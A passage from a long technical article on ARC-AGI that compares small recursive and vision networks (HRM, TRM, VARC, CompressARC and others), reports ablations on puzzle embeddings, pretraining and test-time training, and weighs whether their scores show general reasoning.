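Most of this benefit came during training. ARC Prize trained a network with up to 16 passes, and with only a single pass at test time it still scored over 15 points more than a network trained with a single pass. Further passes at test time helped much less. This is surprising if the network works by slowly correcting its answer. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critical supplement also titled *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, offer a plausible explanation. They compare HRM to diffusion models, image generators that learn to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. HRM is likewise trained to go straight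 from whatever half-finished state it has reached to the correct grid, so a network that has learned to do this well needs few passes.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, found that reusing layers also helps within a pass. Their transformer with 32 different layers solved 23.75% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks with one guess. A four-layer transformer that applied its layers eight times solved 40.0% with the same amount of computing and an eighth of the weights. They then improved the small looping network and reached 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, with the same training data as HRM and TRM. The benefit of reusing layers fits ARC Prize's result, because the ordinary transformer in that test kept the outer loop and so reused its layers too.

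ARC Prize next removed the 400 public training tasks and the ConceptARC tasks from HRM's training data, leaving only the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks. HRM's score fell from 41% to 31%, so it kept about three-quarters of its score without training on any other tasks. ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially test-time training without pretraining. It described gradient descent as using each task's demonstrations to encode a program for that task in the network's weights.

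The experiment doesn't show how much the network learns from a task's own two or three pairs. The network still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together, and practice with symmetry on one may well help with another. A cleaner test would train a separate network on each task, but ARC Prize ran out of time to do this. It guessed that the score would be about 21%, which *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* achieved by training one tiny network per puzzle. The ten points from the other 560 tasks are a quarter of the full score, so general practice with grids also helped HRM.

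Finally, ARC Prize varied the number of versions of each task. With 300 versions instead of 1,000, HRM scored nearly as well, and with 30 it came within 4% of its best result. The versions mattered more for training than for voting on the answer, since a network trained on many versions lost relatively little accuracy when fewer were used for voting. ARC Prize didn't test which kinds of augmentation were responsible, so most of the benefit may have come from one kind, such as the colour swaps.

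### The wrong identifier

ARC Prize published its trained copy of TRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ran that copy on the 400 public evaluation tasks under several conditions. They counted only one answer per task, so their scores are not pass@2.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Correct identifiers, vote over 1,000 versions | 40.00% |
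| Correct identifiers, original version only, no vote | 29.25% |
| The same blank identifier for every task, with the vote | 0% |
| A random identifier for every task, with the vote | 0% |

Voting added almost 11 points. If most of the gain comes from the first few dozen votes, this is consistent with ARC Prize's finding that HRM didn't need many. Voting still missed many correct grids when Gao and colleagues retrained TRM. The correct grid was the top answer for 40.0% of the tasks and somewhere among 1,000 answers for 64.4%, so for about a quarter of the tasks, the network produced the correct grid but ranked another answer above it.

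The zeros follow from the design, because the network receives no demonstrations and can get the rule only from the embedding. A wrong identifier gives it another puzzle's embedding, and a blank one gives it an embedding that belongs to no evaluation task. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the embedding works like a key that retrieves a small program for the task, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the network's answers, not what happens inside it.

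The zeros don't show how the network learned the rule. It could have properly inferred the rule from the demonstrations during training and would still score zero without the right embedding, much as a person who had learned 400 puzzles by number would be lost if someone shuffled the numbers. Roye-Azar and colleagues also write that the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with the training identifiers. This can't be literally true, because the training data includes the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs and an untrained embedding would be useless. They may only mean that the two public sets contain different tasks. Either way, they are right that the network hasn't trained on the answers to the test inputs.

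Roye-Azar and colleagues also read out TRM's answer after each step of its recursion. It scored 38.25% after one step, 40.38% after two and 40.50% after all four of this copy's steps, and going on to six changed nothing. They conclude that the network works almost like one that answers in a single pass. They don't specify how these steps relate to the 16 outer passes, and if all 16 passes ran each time, the test would only show that the inner steps matter little. The conclusion is still likely to be right for ARC, since it matches what ARC Prize found for HRM. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that extra passes hardly helped on ARC, and thought this was because the puzzles usually require only a few transformations.

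### Evidence from Sudoku and mazes

Several groups have studied these networks on Sudoku and mazes, where experiments are easier to interpret. Their results agree with ARC Prize's about the two modules. Ge and colleagues removed HRM's high-level module, doubled the layers in the low-level module, and got about the same Sudoku score. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, September 2026) reported that transformers with a single state matched HRM on Sudoku as long as they repeated their layers.

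Rodrigues and Kang also altered the two states while HRM was running. On Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in H, as Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading predicts. On mazes, the path was mostly in L until the last moment. Replacing L with the L state from a different maze from the fourth step onward spoiled about half of the paths, while doing the same to H had little effect before the final output. H and L therefore don't have fixed roles as planner and worker across tasks. Rodrigues and Kang did not try these interventions on ARC because they considered its tasks too varied for the results to be interpretable.

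Other Sudoku findings may not carry over to ARC. Ge and colleagues raised HRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme from about 55% to over 90% by letting it stop when it predicted that its answer was correct. ARC Prize saw no similar gain on ARC, and Ge and colleagues had not finished their own ARC runs. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the network's error on single Sudoku puzzles from pass to pass. The error typically stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero in one. The network also sometimes failed on a puzzle with only one empty cell, which is far easier than anything it had trained on. They describe this as guessing. Wang and colleagues had described HRM's work on ARC as a steady series of small improvements, but they based this on intermediate grids. Finding out which description fits ARC would require tracking the error from pass to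 pass on ARC tasks too.

### What the embedding holds

Wang and colleagues could have given the network the other demonstration pairs as input, as the 2024 teams did. When ARC Prize asked them about this, they replied that they had compared the two approaches in earlier versions. Showing examples had worked well on larger ARC-like collections, they said, but puzzle embeddings had worked significantly better on the small official one. This is reasonable, since a network must practise on many different rules before it can infer a new one from examples, and 960 tasks may be too few. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison, and the HRM paper contains no figures for it.

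The best evidence about what such an embedding contains comes from VARC, the image-based system of Hu and colleagues, which also has one embedding of 512 numbers per task. Unlike HRM, VARC trains on the public training tasks first and then adapts to each test task separately. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that VARC barely used the embeddings of test tasks, since its score hardly fell when they fixed a test task's embedding at random values. VARC can do without the embeddings because it retrains its 18 million weights for one task at a time, so the weights can hold the rule, whereas HRM and TRM train one set of weights on hundreds of tasks at once and need something to tell the tasks apart.

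Deliège and colleagues then froze VARC's weights and trained only the embedding. This solved 17% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, although the embedding makes up less than 0.01% of the network's parameters. To check that the embedding captured each puzzle's rule, they made a simple set of puzzles with 15 rules, built from moves such as "shift one cell left" and "grow in all directions". A simple classifier identified every test puzzle's rule from the embedding alone. They also tested puzzles that shift an object by various distances. The embeddings could represent new combinations within the range of shifts the network had trained on, but not shifts beyond it.

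An embedding can therefore represent a rule, at least if the network already knows the operations involved. In TRM, the embedding alone appears not to be enough. McGovern took a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained only new embeddings for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and it solved almost none of them. Training all the weights worked considerably better, which suggests that TRM's shared network also has to learn part of each rule, and that ARC Prize was right to speak of programs in the weights. But the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were much harder than any this model had trained on, so embeddings alone might still be enough for easier tasks.

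*Slots, Transitions, Loops* (2026) presents a looping network that computes its description of a task directly from the demonstration pairs, with an optional table entry for each task. Such a design can in principle handle a task that arrives after training, whereas HRM and TRM have to train again. A full run of TRM takes about two days on four Nvidia H100 processors. The 2025 contest allowed roughly a thirty-second of that computing, so McGovern trained his entry on public tasks beforehand and used the contest time only to fine-tune it.

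## Experiments that separate pretraining from test-time training, late 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize could only guess how HRM would score if it trained on one task at a time. Between late 2025 and October 2026, several researchers ran that experiment on other networks and measured how much training on other tasks adds. Their results help show how much of a score comes from pretraining, meaning any training before the test tasks arrive, and how much comes from training on the test tasks' demonstration pairs.

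### The shortest description of one puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) present a system called CompressARC. For each puzzle, it creates a network with 76,000 random weights, trains it for 2,000 steps on that puzzle alone and takes the answer from the network's output.

The method follows the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation of the data that takes the fewest bits to write down. Liao and Gu consider programs that print every grid of a puzzle and may print anything in place of the missing answer. Storing the known grids cell by cell makes a program long, so a short program has to use what the grids have in common, and the answer it prints will probably follow the same rule.

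Nobody can search through all programs, so Liao and Gu consider only those that work in three steps:

1. Draw a block of random numbers, z.
2. Pass z through a neural network that gives each colour a probability in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
3. Draw the grids from these probabilities.

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and with well-chosen seeds the program prints the known grids exactly. The less probable the wanted result, the longer the seed has to be. The expected length of the two seeds is what training reduces:

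> loss = bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct the known grids

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen distribution of z and plain noise. The second is the sum of −log₂ p over the known cells, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct colour. Both change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can replace a search.

The L-shape task has five known grids of 49 cells, 245 in all. A network that gives all ten colours equal probability needs 3.3 bits to correct each cell, or 814 bits in total. One that puts 99% on the right colour everywhere needs fewer than 4 bits for all the cells together. The network has to use z to record where the L-shapes are, because their positions can't be predicted. But a rule about notches predicts all five dark-blue cells with almost no extra bits, and the same rule fills the four notches in the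 missing answer.

Liao and Gu treat the seeds as most of the program's length. Their loss has no term for the weights, although the program would have to contain them too. Even at one bit each, the 76,000 weights would take up more space than the grids of a large ARC puzzle written out in full, so the system doesn't literally search for the shortest program. The theory is better read as a reason for penalising information in z.

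CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the public training tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks when Liao and Gu trained it on each puzzle's pairs in the usual way.

Liao and Gu built knowledge about ARC into CompressARC by hand, using the public training tasks to design its layers. These layers can add up a row, shift a grid by one cell or carry a value along a line. Rotating, flipping or recolouring a puzzle changes the network's output in the same way. In Chollet's terms, these built-in features are priors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the layers from that of the loss.

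In one training puzzle, light-blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and each side box takes a colour that depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines, and after 350 it was putting the right colours in the side boxes. By the end, only 4 of the 18 parts of z still held information, including the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours.

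### All the puzzles at once, from scratch

In December 2025, Mithil Vakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* described a transformer with four layers and 28 million weights that solved 27.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks for $2. Its eight-layer successor, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (2026), solved 44% after an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Renting the card for training and answering all the tasks cost 67 cents, whereas ARC Prize's run of TRM cost $1.76 per task. The eight-layer model also solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

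Like HRM and TRM, Vakde's network starts from random weights, trains on the demonstration pairs of all the tasks together, and answers from the test input and a puzzle embedding. But it makes no repeated passes and writes the output cell by cell, as a language model does. It also uses a single embedding for all augmented versions of a task.

With a shared embedding, the network can't tell from a recoloured L-shape input which colour to give the notches, because that colour appears only in the outputs. This is probably why Vakde's program no longer swaps such colours.

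Vakde then changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| No puzzle embeddings | 24% |
| Cells numbered in one long line | 24% |
| A separate training run for each task | 20% |

The full model gives each cell three coordinates, for its row, its column and the grid it belongs to, so an output cell has the same row and column coordinates as the input cell it corresponds to. Without these coordinates the model loses 20 points, which is consistent with GPT-4's trouble with columns.

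Vakde's network scored 24% without embeddings, whereas TRM solved nothing when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it the wrong identifiers. They disabled the embeddings of a network that was already trained, but Vakde trained one that never had any, so it could presumably learn to recognise many tasks from how their inputs look.

When trained on each task separately, Vakde's model scored 20%, the same as CompressARC. More than half of the full model's score therefore depends on training with the other tasks, even though every task has its own rule. Chance also matters at this scale, as Vakde's model solved 55% of the tasks in at least one of several runs.

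### Practice first, then one task at a time

VARC, the image-based system of Hu and colleagues, does pretrain. Its 18-million-weight network first trains on the 400 public training tasks, with 1,000 extra examples of each from RE-ARC. For each test task, the program copies the network, trains the copy for about 70 seconds on 51 versions of that task, and takes a vote among its predictions for 510 views of the test input. VARC solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% of those of ARC-AGI-2. A combination of several trained networks reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the average person's 60.2% in H-ARC.

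The program enlarges each grid by a whole-number factor and places it somewhere on a canvas of 64 by 64 cells. The network reads the canvas in two-by-two patches, so a patch can cover several colours, as it would in a photograph. Without these choices and two-dimensional position encoding, the same network solved only 26.8% of the puzzles. Random enlargement alone accounted for 6.2 points.

Hu and colleagues varied how much the network practised before the test:

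| Pretraining | Public evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4% |
| 16 tasks | 43.1% |
| 80 tasks | 49.6% |
| 400 tasks | 54.5% |
| 400 tasks, without the RE-ARC examples | 31.5% |

Pretraining on sixteen tasks gave more than half of the benefit of pretraining on 400. More surprisingly, the last row shows that pretraining on 400 tasks with only the official demonstration pairs added just five points over no pretraining. Sixteen tasks, presumably with a thousand examples each, did far better. The network seems to need many examples of each rule, perhaps because they teach it to carry out an operation exactly.

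Hu and colleagues also tried U-Nets, and the best solved 48.3%. Liao and Gu's U-Net had solved almost nothing, so the obstacle was a lack of pretraining, augmentation or both, rather than the type of network.

### Searching for a vector instead of changing the weights

HRM, TRM and Vakde's model train on the test tasks' demonstration pairs during their main training run. McGovern's contest entry tested whether an already trained TRM could adapt to new tasks. It started from a TRM that had been trained on 1,280 public tasks and scored 10% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. In the contest, the program trained new embeddings for the first quarter of the time and then all the weights. After 12,500 steps, the network solved eight of the 120 semi-private tasks (6.67%).

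Training from random weights for the same number of steps would have left the score near zero, so pretraining helped a great deal. Variety in the practice tasks may also have helped, since a copy trained for longer on 230 hard tasks scored only 1.27%. McGovern treats these figures cautiously because slightly different entries based on the same pretrained network scored from 3.33% to 6.67%.

Training the embeddings alone had failed for McGovern's TRM, but an older system relied entirely on a similar search. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, built the Latent Program Network, which represents a rule as a vector of 256 numbers:

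1. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each demonstration pair into a vector, and the program averages the vectors.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the averaged vector until another part, the decoder, reproduces the demonstration outputs from their inputs. The weights stay fixed.
3. The decoder applies the adjusted vector to the test input.

The encoder produces a quick estimate of the rule, and the search corrects it. TRM has no encoder, so its new embeddings start without this estimate.

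Macfarlane and Bonnet trained a network of 178 million weights on RE-ARC for two days. The search raised the network's score from 7.75% to 15.5% on the public evaluation tasks, and from 68.75% to about 80% on the public training tasks, whose rules RE-ARC covers. The gap between 80% and 15.5% suggests that the search is much better at finding rules the network has practised than new ones.

The figure is close to the 17% that VARC solved when Deliège and colleagues trained only its embedding. VARC solved 53.8% when all its weights could change. Starting from eight different embeddings and keeping the best raised the embedding-only result to only 18.5%, and applying two embeddings one after the other raised it to 20.3%.

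Their results on puzzles that shift an object by various distances show why. Although VARC had already trained on all 400 training tasks, training only its embeddings solved just 19.8% of these puzzles, while training its weights solved all of them. The pretrained network evidently lacked a general way to move an object a given distance, and could learn one from a few examples only by changing its weights.

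Changing the weights during test-time training made the rule harder to inspect. Deliège and colleagues ran test-time training on tasks VARC had already been trained on and checked whether it recovered the embeddings learned for them. The original embedding was among the five nearest to the new one for 86% of tasks when they trained only the embedding, but for only 6.5% when they trained the weights as well. They therefore tried training the embedding first and then the weights, which raised the score slightly, to 55.2%.

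Macfarlane and Bonnet's result for ordinary test-time training, which changes the weights, doesn't fit the others. The method's best score was 16.0%, only half a point above that of their vector search. McGovern suspects that TRM's fuller set of augmentations accounts for part of the difference between TRM and the Latent Program Network. Limited augmentation could also explain the weak test-time training result, since Akyürek and colleagues solved fewer than half as many tasks without augmentation.

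### Equal amounts of training

Published scores for VARC and TRM can't show how much each kind of training contributes, because VARC trains on RE-ARC's extra examples, while TRM trains on all the test tasks together and makes many more passes over the data. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) trains both networks under the same regime, without RE-ARC and with adaptation to one test task at a time.

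They measured training by how often the network sees a demonstration pair:

> presentations = pairs × versions of each pair × repeats

For a task with three pairs, VARC's usual test-time training uses 3 × 51 × 100 = 15,300 presentations, and TRM's uses 3 × 1,001 × 100 = 300,300. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tested each total with both 51 and 1,001 versions. They combined these four settings with five amounts of pretraining, including none, for 20 runs per network on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The table gives the best score in each group.

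| Pretraining | Test-time training | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,300 presentations | 26.1% | 2.4% |
| None | 300,300 presentations | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Training tasks | 15,300 presentations | 34.9% | 32.3% |
| Training tasks | 300,300 presentations | 40.0% | 37.5% |

More test-time training raised the score in all 20 matched comparisons, typically by five or six points. It also increased VARC's time per task from about two minutes to almost half an hour.

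Twenty times as much test-time training improved VARC's score about as much as pretraining on the 400 training tasks. TRM depended much more on pretraining, and additional test-time training could not replace it in the same way. TRM scored 19.6% from scratch, close to the 21% that ARC Prize had guessed for HRM.

VARC's 35.5% also weakens Liao and Gu's claim that traditional deep learning could not achieve CompressARC's performance without other data. VARC is a fairly standard vision network with over 200 times as many weights as CompressARC, and it scored much higher using the same two or three pairs. However, it relied on many augmented copies of those pairs, while CompressARC has the symmetries built in.

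Small differences in the table mean little, because each setting had only one run and the table shows the best of several settings. More pretraining did not reliably improve scores. Spreading pretraining over 1,001 versions of each task instead of 51 lowered VARC's score in all eight comparisons.

VARC's best score here is 14.5 points below its published 54.5%, even though the published version used shorter test-time training. The most likely reason is that the published version trained on RE-ARC's examples, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' own test without them. TRM's best score is 7 points below its published 44.6%, perhaps because the published version learns from all the test tasks together.

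### Do the repeated passes matter?

HRM and TRM run a small network over its own output many times, and VARC and Vakde's model reach similar or higher scores without doing so. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, studied the looping networks on six kinds of problem, including ARC, Sudoku, mazes and arithmetic puzzles. Their own model, which has 13.6 million weights and uses puzzle embeddings as HRM and TRM do, solved 59.5% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 11.67% in ARC-AGI-2. A network without loops solved 33.5% and 1.67%.

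They attribute much of the variation between looping networks to how people train them. In arithmetic puzzles with missing operators, the network solved 71.2% of the puzzles whose results were larger than any in training when the gradient ran back through two rounds of two updates, but 17.9% with three rounds of one update. A set of stabilising measures, including gradient limits and random noise added during training, made scores on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, much more consistent between runs.

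The cause of the ARC score is less clear. Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran the gradient test only on arithmetic and the stability test only on Sudoku and the Game of Life. Large training batches, another of their main recommendations, can't explain the score, since the ARC model used the same batch size as TRM. The ARC model also had an extra layer that mixes neighbouring cells, which their standard design lacks. Although they describe HRM and TRM as retrained, those networks' ARC-AGI-1 scores match the original papers' to the decimal, so the comparison may mix old and new runs.

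On ARC-AGI-1, separate fast and slow modules did slightly worse than one shared module, and extra passes at test time helped little. Both results confirm earlier work.

In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) used extra computing more effectively on other puzzles. They ran 100 copies of TRM on the same puzzle, added random noise at each pass and kept the answer that the network rated most likely to be correct. This raised TRM's score on hard Sudoku from 87.3% to 98.75% with no change to its weights. They also report gains on ARC-AGI-2, but McGovern found that TRM's estimates of whether it had solved a task were unreliable on unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which would limit this way of choosing answers.

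Loops help less in networks that represent rows and columns better. They added 26 points for Shakhvalieva and colleagues, whose networks read a grid as one line of 900 cells. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe a looped version of VARC as only slightly better than the original, though with fewer weights.

### Together or separately

The results conflict most clearly on whether to train on all the test tasks together or on each one separately. Vakde's score more than doubled when the tasks shared one training run, and McGovern found joint training more efficient for TRM. But VARC scored about ten points higher when it adapted to each task separately. Hu and colleagues suspect that long training on all the test tasks makes the network forget what it learned in pretraining.

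The results are compatible if networks need to learn common operations from many tasks at some stage. VARC learns them before the test, while Vakde's network starts untrained and must learn them from the tasks it is given. Joint training would then substitute for pretraining.

The evidence on embeddings is harder to reconcile. Vakde's network uses one embedding per task. McGovern tried something similar in TRM, with one embedding for the task and another for the augmentation, and it did worse than TRM's usual design, which gives each augmented version of a task its own embedding. Yet TRM's embeddings for versions of the same task were no more alike than those for different tasks, so the network had apparently not learned that the versions belonged together.

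In *TraceViT*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a later descendant of VARC considerably more information before the test. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to rewrite the programs behind RE-ARC and a similar collection so that each program carries out its rule one step at a time. They then trained a looped network to produce the intermediate grids as well as the final one. The network solved 67.8% of ARC-AGI-1 and 24.3% of ARC-AGI-2, the latter about three times VARC's score.

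Not all of that gain comes from the intermediate steps. For ARC-AGI-2, Liu and colleagues trained on about 878,000 examples of 891 tasks, while VARC was trained only on ARC-AGI-1 material. Their network also reads the demonstration pairs directly at every pass, whereas VARC can learn from them only through test-time training. On ARC-AGI-1, they found that the intermediate steps helped only when the network also had the demonstrations and a running summary of the objects in the grid.

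## The dispute over whether these methods count as general reasoning

By 2026 several small networks had solved around half of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 by training on the tasks' own demonstration pairs. The argument that such a score shows the ability ARC was built to measure has four steps:

1. Every ARC task has its own rule, and a solver has to work it out from a few examples.
2. A system that trains during the test learns this rule from the demonstration pairs, which every solver receives.
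3. The answers to the test inputs stay hidden, and there are far too many possible grids for a lucky guess.
4. So a correct grid shows that the system has acquired a new skill from a few examples.

Step 3 holds up best. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde answers the accusation of "training on test" by saying that the phrase means training on the hidden answers, which his network never saw. ARC Prize also found no data leakage in HRM, although it was sceptical of much else in the HRM paper. Step 2 omits that most of these systems also learn from other puzzles and from their developers' choices. Step 4 assumes that a correct grid comes from the right rule.

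### Puzzles the network has not trained on

ARC Prize calls it a major limitation that HRM can only answer puzzles whose identifiers it saw in training. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that their copy of TRM scored zero with the wrong identifiers, and they likewise ask how easily it could handle genuinely new tasks. Kellogg was blunter in a short Bluesky thread, *HRM confirmed by ARC-AGI team, but also dismissed as non-generalizable*. He concluded that HRM "mostly just memorized answers", though he accepted the score as legitimate.

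Kellogg's phrase is wrong if taken literally. HRM could have memorised the outputs of the demonstration pairs, but the test input has a different output, so a network that had only stored the known grids would get it wrong. ARC Prize similarly attributed most of the score to "memorizing solutions", but it also described the same process as writing a program into the weights, a description that fits the evidence better.

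The limitation is real, but it applies to the finished network. The program that trained the network can train it again on a new puzzle, and the ARChitects' program does this for every task. In Chollet's 2019 terms, the training procedure is the intelligent system, so a critic who tests only the finished network is testing the wrong system.

Defenders can also reply that every solver has to change in some way before it can answer. Chollet and colleagues apply the term "test-time adaptation" to both gradient descent and search, including a language model's chain of thought. A model that reads the demonstrations in its prompt keeps the same weights, but its internal state changes with every example, and its answer depends on that state. A person who studies the L-shape task for half a minute also changes, by forming a new memory. According to the news site The Decoder, Chollet sees models that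 adapt while running as support for his view that intelligence is a process of adaptation.

This reply refutes the claim that training on the examples is cheating in itself, but some forms of adaptation are still more useful than others. A language model can read a new puzzle and answer it within minutes, while ARC Prize took over nine hours to train HRM for 100 new puzzles.

### Puzzles that arrive together

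HRM, TRM, Vakde's models and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network train on the demonstration pairs of all the test tasks at once. Critics of Vakde's first model objected that test-time training normally handles one task at a time, and he accepts the objection. None of the other 399 tasks has the same rule as the L-shape task, but they are full of shapes, gaps and repeated colours, so a network can learn from them what a shape is and what kinds of puzzle the test contains.

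Part of the dispute was over whether the rules allowed training on the test puzzles. Some readers thought ARC Prize's testing policy forbade it, because the policy says that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". Vakde thinks "the test taker" means the human designer, who could otherwise build a solver around the hidden tasks. The organisers verified scores for HRM and TRM, which both train on the test puzzles, and this supports his reading.

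The rules don't specify what a score means, however. Vakde, posting on the forum Hacker News as evilmathkid, compared his network to someone "born during the exam" who gets a textbook and the questions and learns everything on the spot. A critic, TZubiri, suspected that the method encourages overfitting. Vakde called this a fair concern but pointed out that his network had done about as well as TRM on hidden puzzles. TZubiri objected that training on a benchmark's test set makes a model good at that benchmark but not generally useful. The score on hidden puzzles is good evidence that Vakde had not tuned his network to the public tasks, but it doesn't show that the network is useful for anything except ARC.

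Vakde's first model also learned to predict the input grids, including the test inputs. He explains why in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*. He had spent three hours solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by hand and noticed that he would form a hypothesis from the demonstrations, look at the test input and immediately correct it. The L-shape task shows how this can happen. Someone who has noticed only the three orientations in the demonstrations learns from the test input that the rule must also cover a fourth. The test input is evidence about the rule, and people use it without anyone objecting. (His second model no longer trains on inputs and scores higher, though he changed many other things as well.)

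### One puzzle alone

Researchers can test the objection to training on all the puzzles together by giving the system one puzzle, with no others to train on, and seeing whether it can still solve it. The table gives results on the 400 public evaluation tasks. In the first column, the network starts from random weights and trains only on the demonstration pairs for the task it must solve. In the second, it trains on the public training tasks beforehand. The TRM and VARC figures in these columns are the best that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck obtained, and their program reset the network after every task.

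| Network | One task, no practice | One task, after practice | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | not tested | 20% |
| Vakde's second model | 20% | not tested | 44% |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% | 44.6% |
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% | 54.5% |

So these networks can learn a rule from two or three examples alone in between a fifth and a third of the tasks. They still rely on what their developers built in, which is layers suited to ARC grids for CompressARC and augmentation for the others. Even so, the results in the first column are the best evidence that these methods count as general reasoning, because neither the other test puzzles nor earlier training can explain them.

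The critics are right that the published scores include more than this, most clearly for Vakde's model. But TRM gets most of the way back to its published score if it practises on the public training tasks first, which the organisers intended solvers to do. Most of what the other test puzzles taught it could therefore have come from ordinary practice. (VARC's published score also reflects the extra RE-ARC examples.)

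A person also comes to a single puzzle after years of seeing objects move, touch and hide one another, so the second column is the fairer comparison with the average person's 60.2%.

### Knowledge that comes with the augmentations

Vakde, one of the harshest critics of augmentation, writes that he hates having used it. He lists it with synthetic data and hand-designed features as a kind of cheating that he hopes better methods will make unnecessary. A developer who writes code to rotate grids and swap colours already knows that a puzzle stays consistent under these changes, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Without augmentation, the system of Akyürek and colleagues solved fewer than half as many tasks.

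But people have this knowledge too. Rotation and symmetry are on Chollet's list of core knowledge, and the assignment of colours to digits is arbitrary. The digits can mislead solvers that read them, but not people, who see colours. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle whose solution is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gives the wrong answer on the test input. Swapping colours during training teaches a network to ignore the numbers, which people do without trying.

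The use of augmentation is therefore a weak objection to calling the result reasoning, though a better one to calling it general. Someone had to know ARC well enough to choose transformations that suit its puzzles, and other kinds of puzzles would need different ones.

### Three solvers under Chollet's formula

Chollet's formula measures how far a solver generalises from its examples, divided by the priors and experience it needed. Applying it to the L-shape task requires first deciding what counts as a prior and what counts as experience.

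| Solver | Priors | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, a puzzle-embedding network | Its design and the choice of augmentations | The two demonstration pairs, plus the pairs of hundreds of other tasks |
| The ARChitects' fine-tuned language model | The same kind of augmentations, plus everything its weights hold from text and from practice on ARC-like puzzles | The two demonstration pairs |
| A person | Core knowledge, plus schooling and any puzzles solved before | The two demonstration pairs |

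The experience entry for TRM depends on what counts as the solver. TRM's program turns the two pairs into about 2,000 versions and shows them to the network repeatedly. If the network is the solver, every repeat counts as experience under the formula. If the whole program is the solver, only the two original pairs count, once each, and the computation that follows does not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, the priors are worth 0.2 of a solution, the information in the examples is worth 0.4, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6, with value and skill both 1. The whole program then scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.0. A network that has to see the information ten times scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 4.0) = 0.14. Chollet's view that the training procedure is the intelligent system supports using the higher score, so the formula doesn't penalise gradient descent for being slow.

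This measure penalises the language model. If the model's weights already contain 0.8 of the solution when the test begins, at most 0.2 is left to find. Even if the examples count for only 0.1, its intelligence is at most 0.2 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.22. A language model trained on a huge number of similar puzzles can therefore get the highest benchmark score while ranking lowest in intelligence by this measure.

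The person's result depends on how much of the rule comes from early childhood and how much from later learning. Nobody knows this, so the formula can't rank the three solvers. It does show that the dispute about the language model is over its practice before the test, and that the dispute about TRM is over what counts as the solver and what counts as its training.

### Whether a correct grid comes from the right rule

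ARC Prize also objected that the program HRM learns stays implicit, and guessed that it would not generalise. A fine-tuned language model that writes out a grid also leaves its rule implicit. Researchers can't read the rule from the weights, so they have to test for it indirectly. The "right" rule is the one the puzzle's designer had in mind, but Hu and colleagues point out that a few tasks allow several plausible rules.

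In a study by Beger and colleagues, from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, three reasoning models worked on the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC and had to give both an output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the designer's idea, those that fitted the demonstrations for some other reason, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations. They also sorted rules that people had written for an earlier study. The figures below are for first attempts, with the models reading grids as text and able to run Python code.

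| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, Claude produced the correct grid with a wrong rule. The solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. That rule would fail on many other rows.

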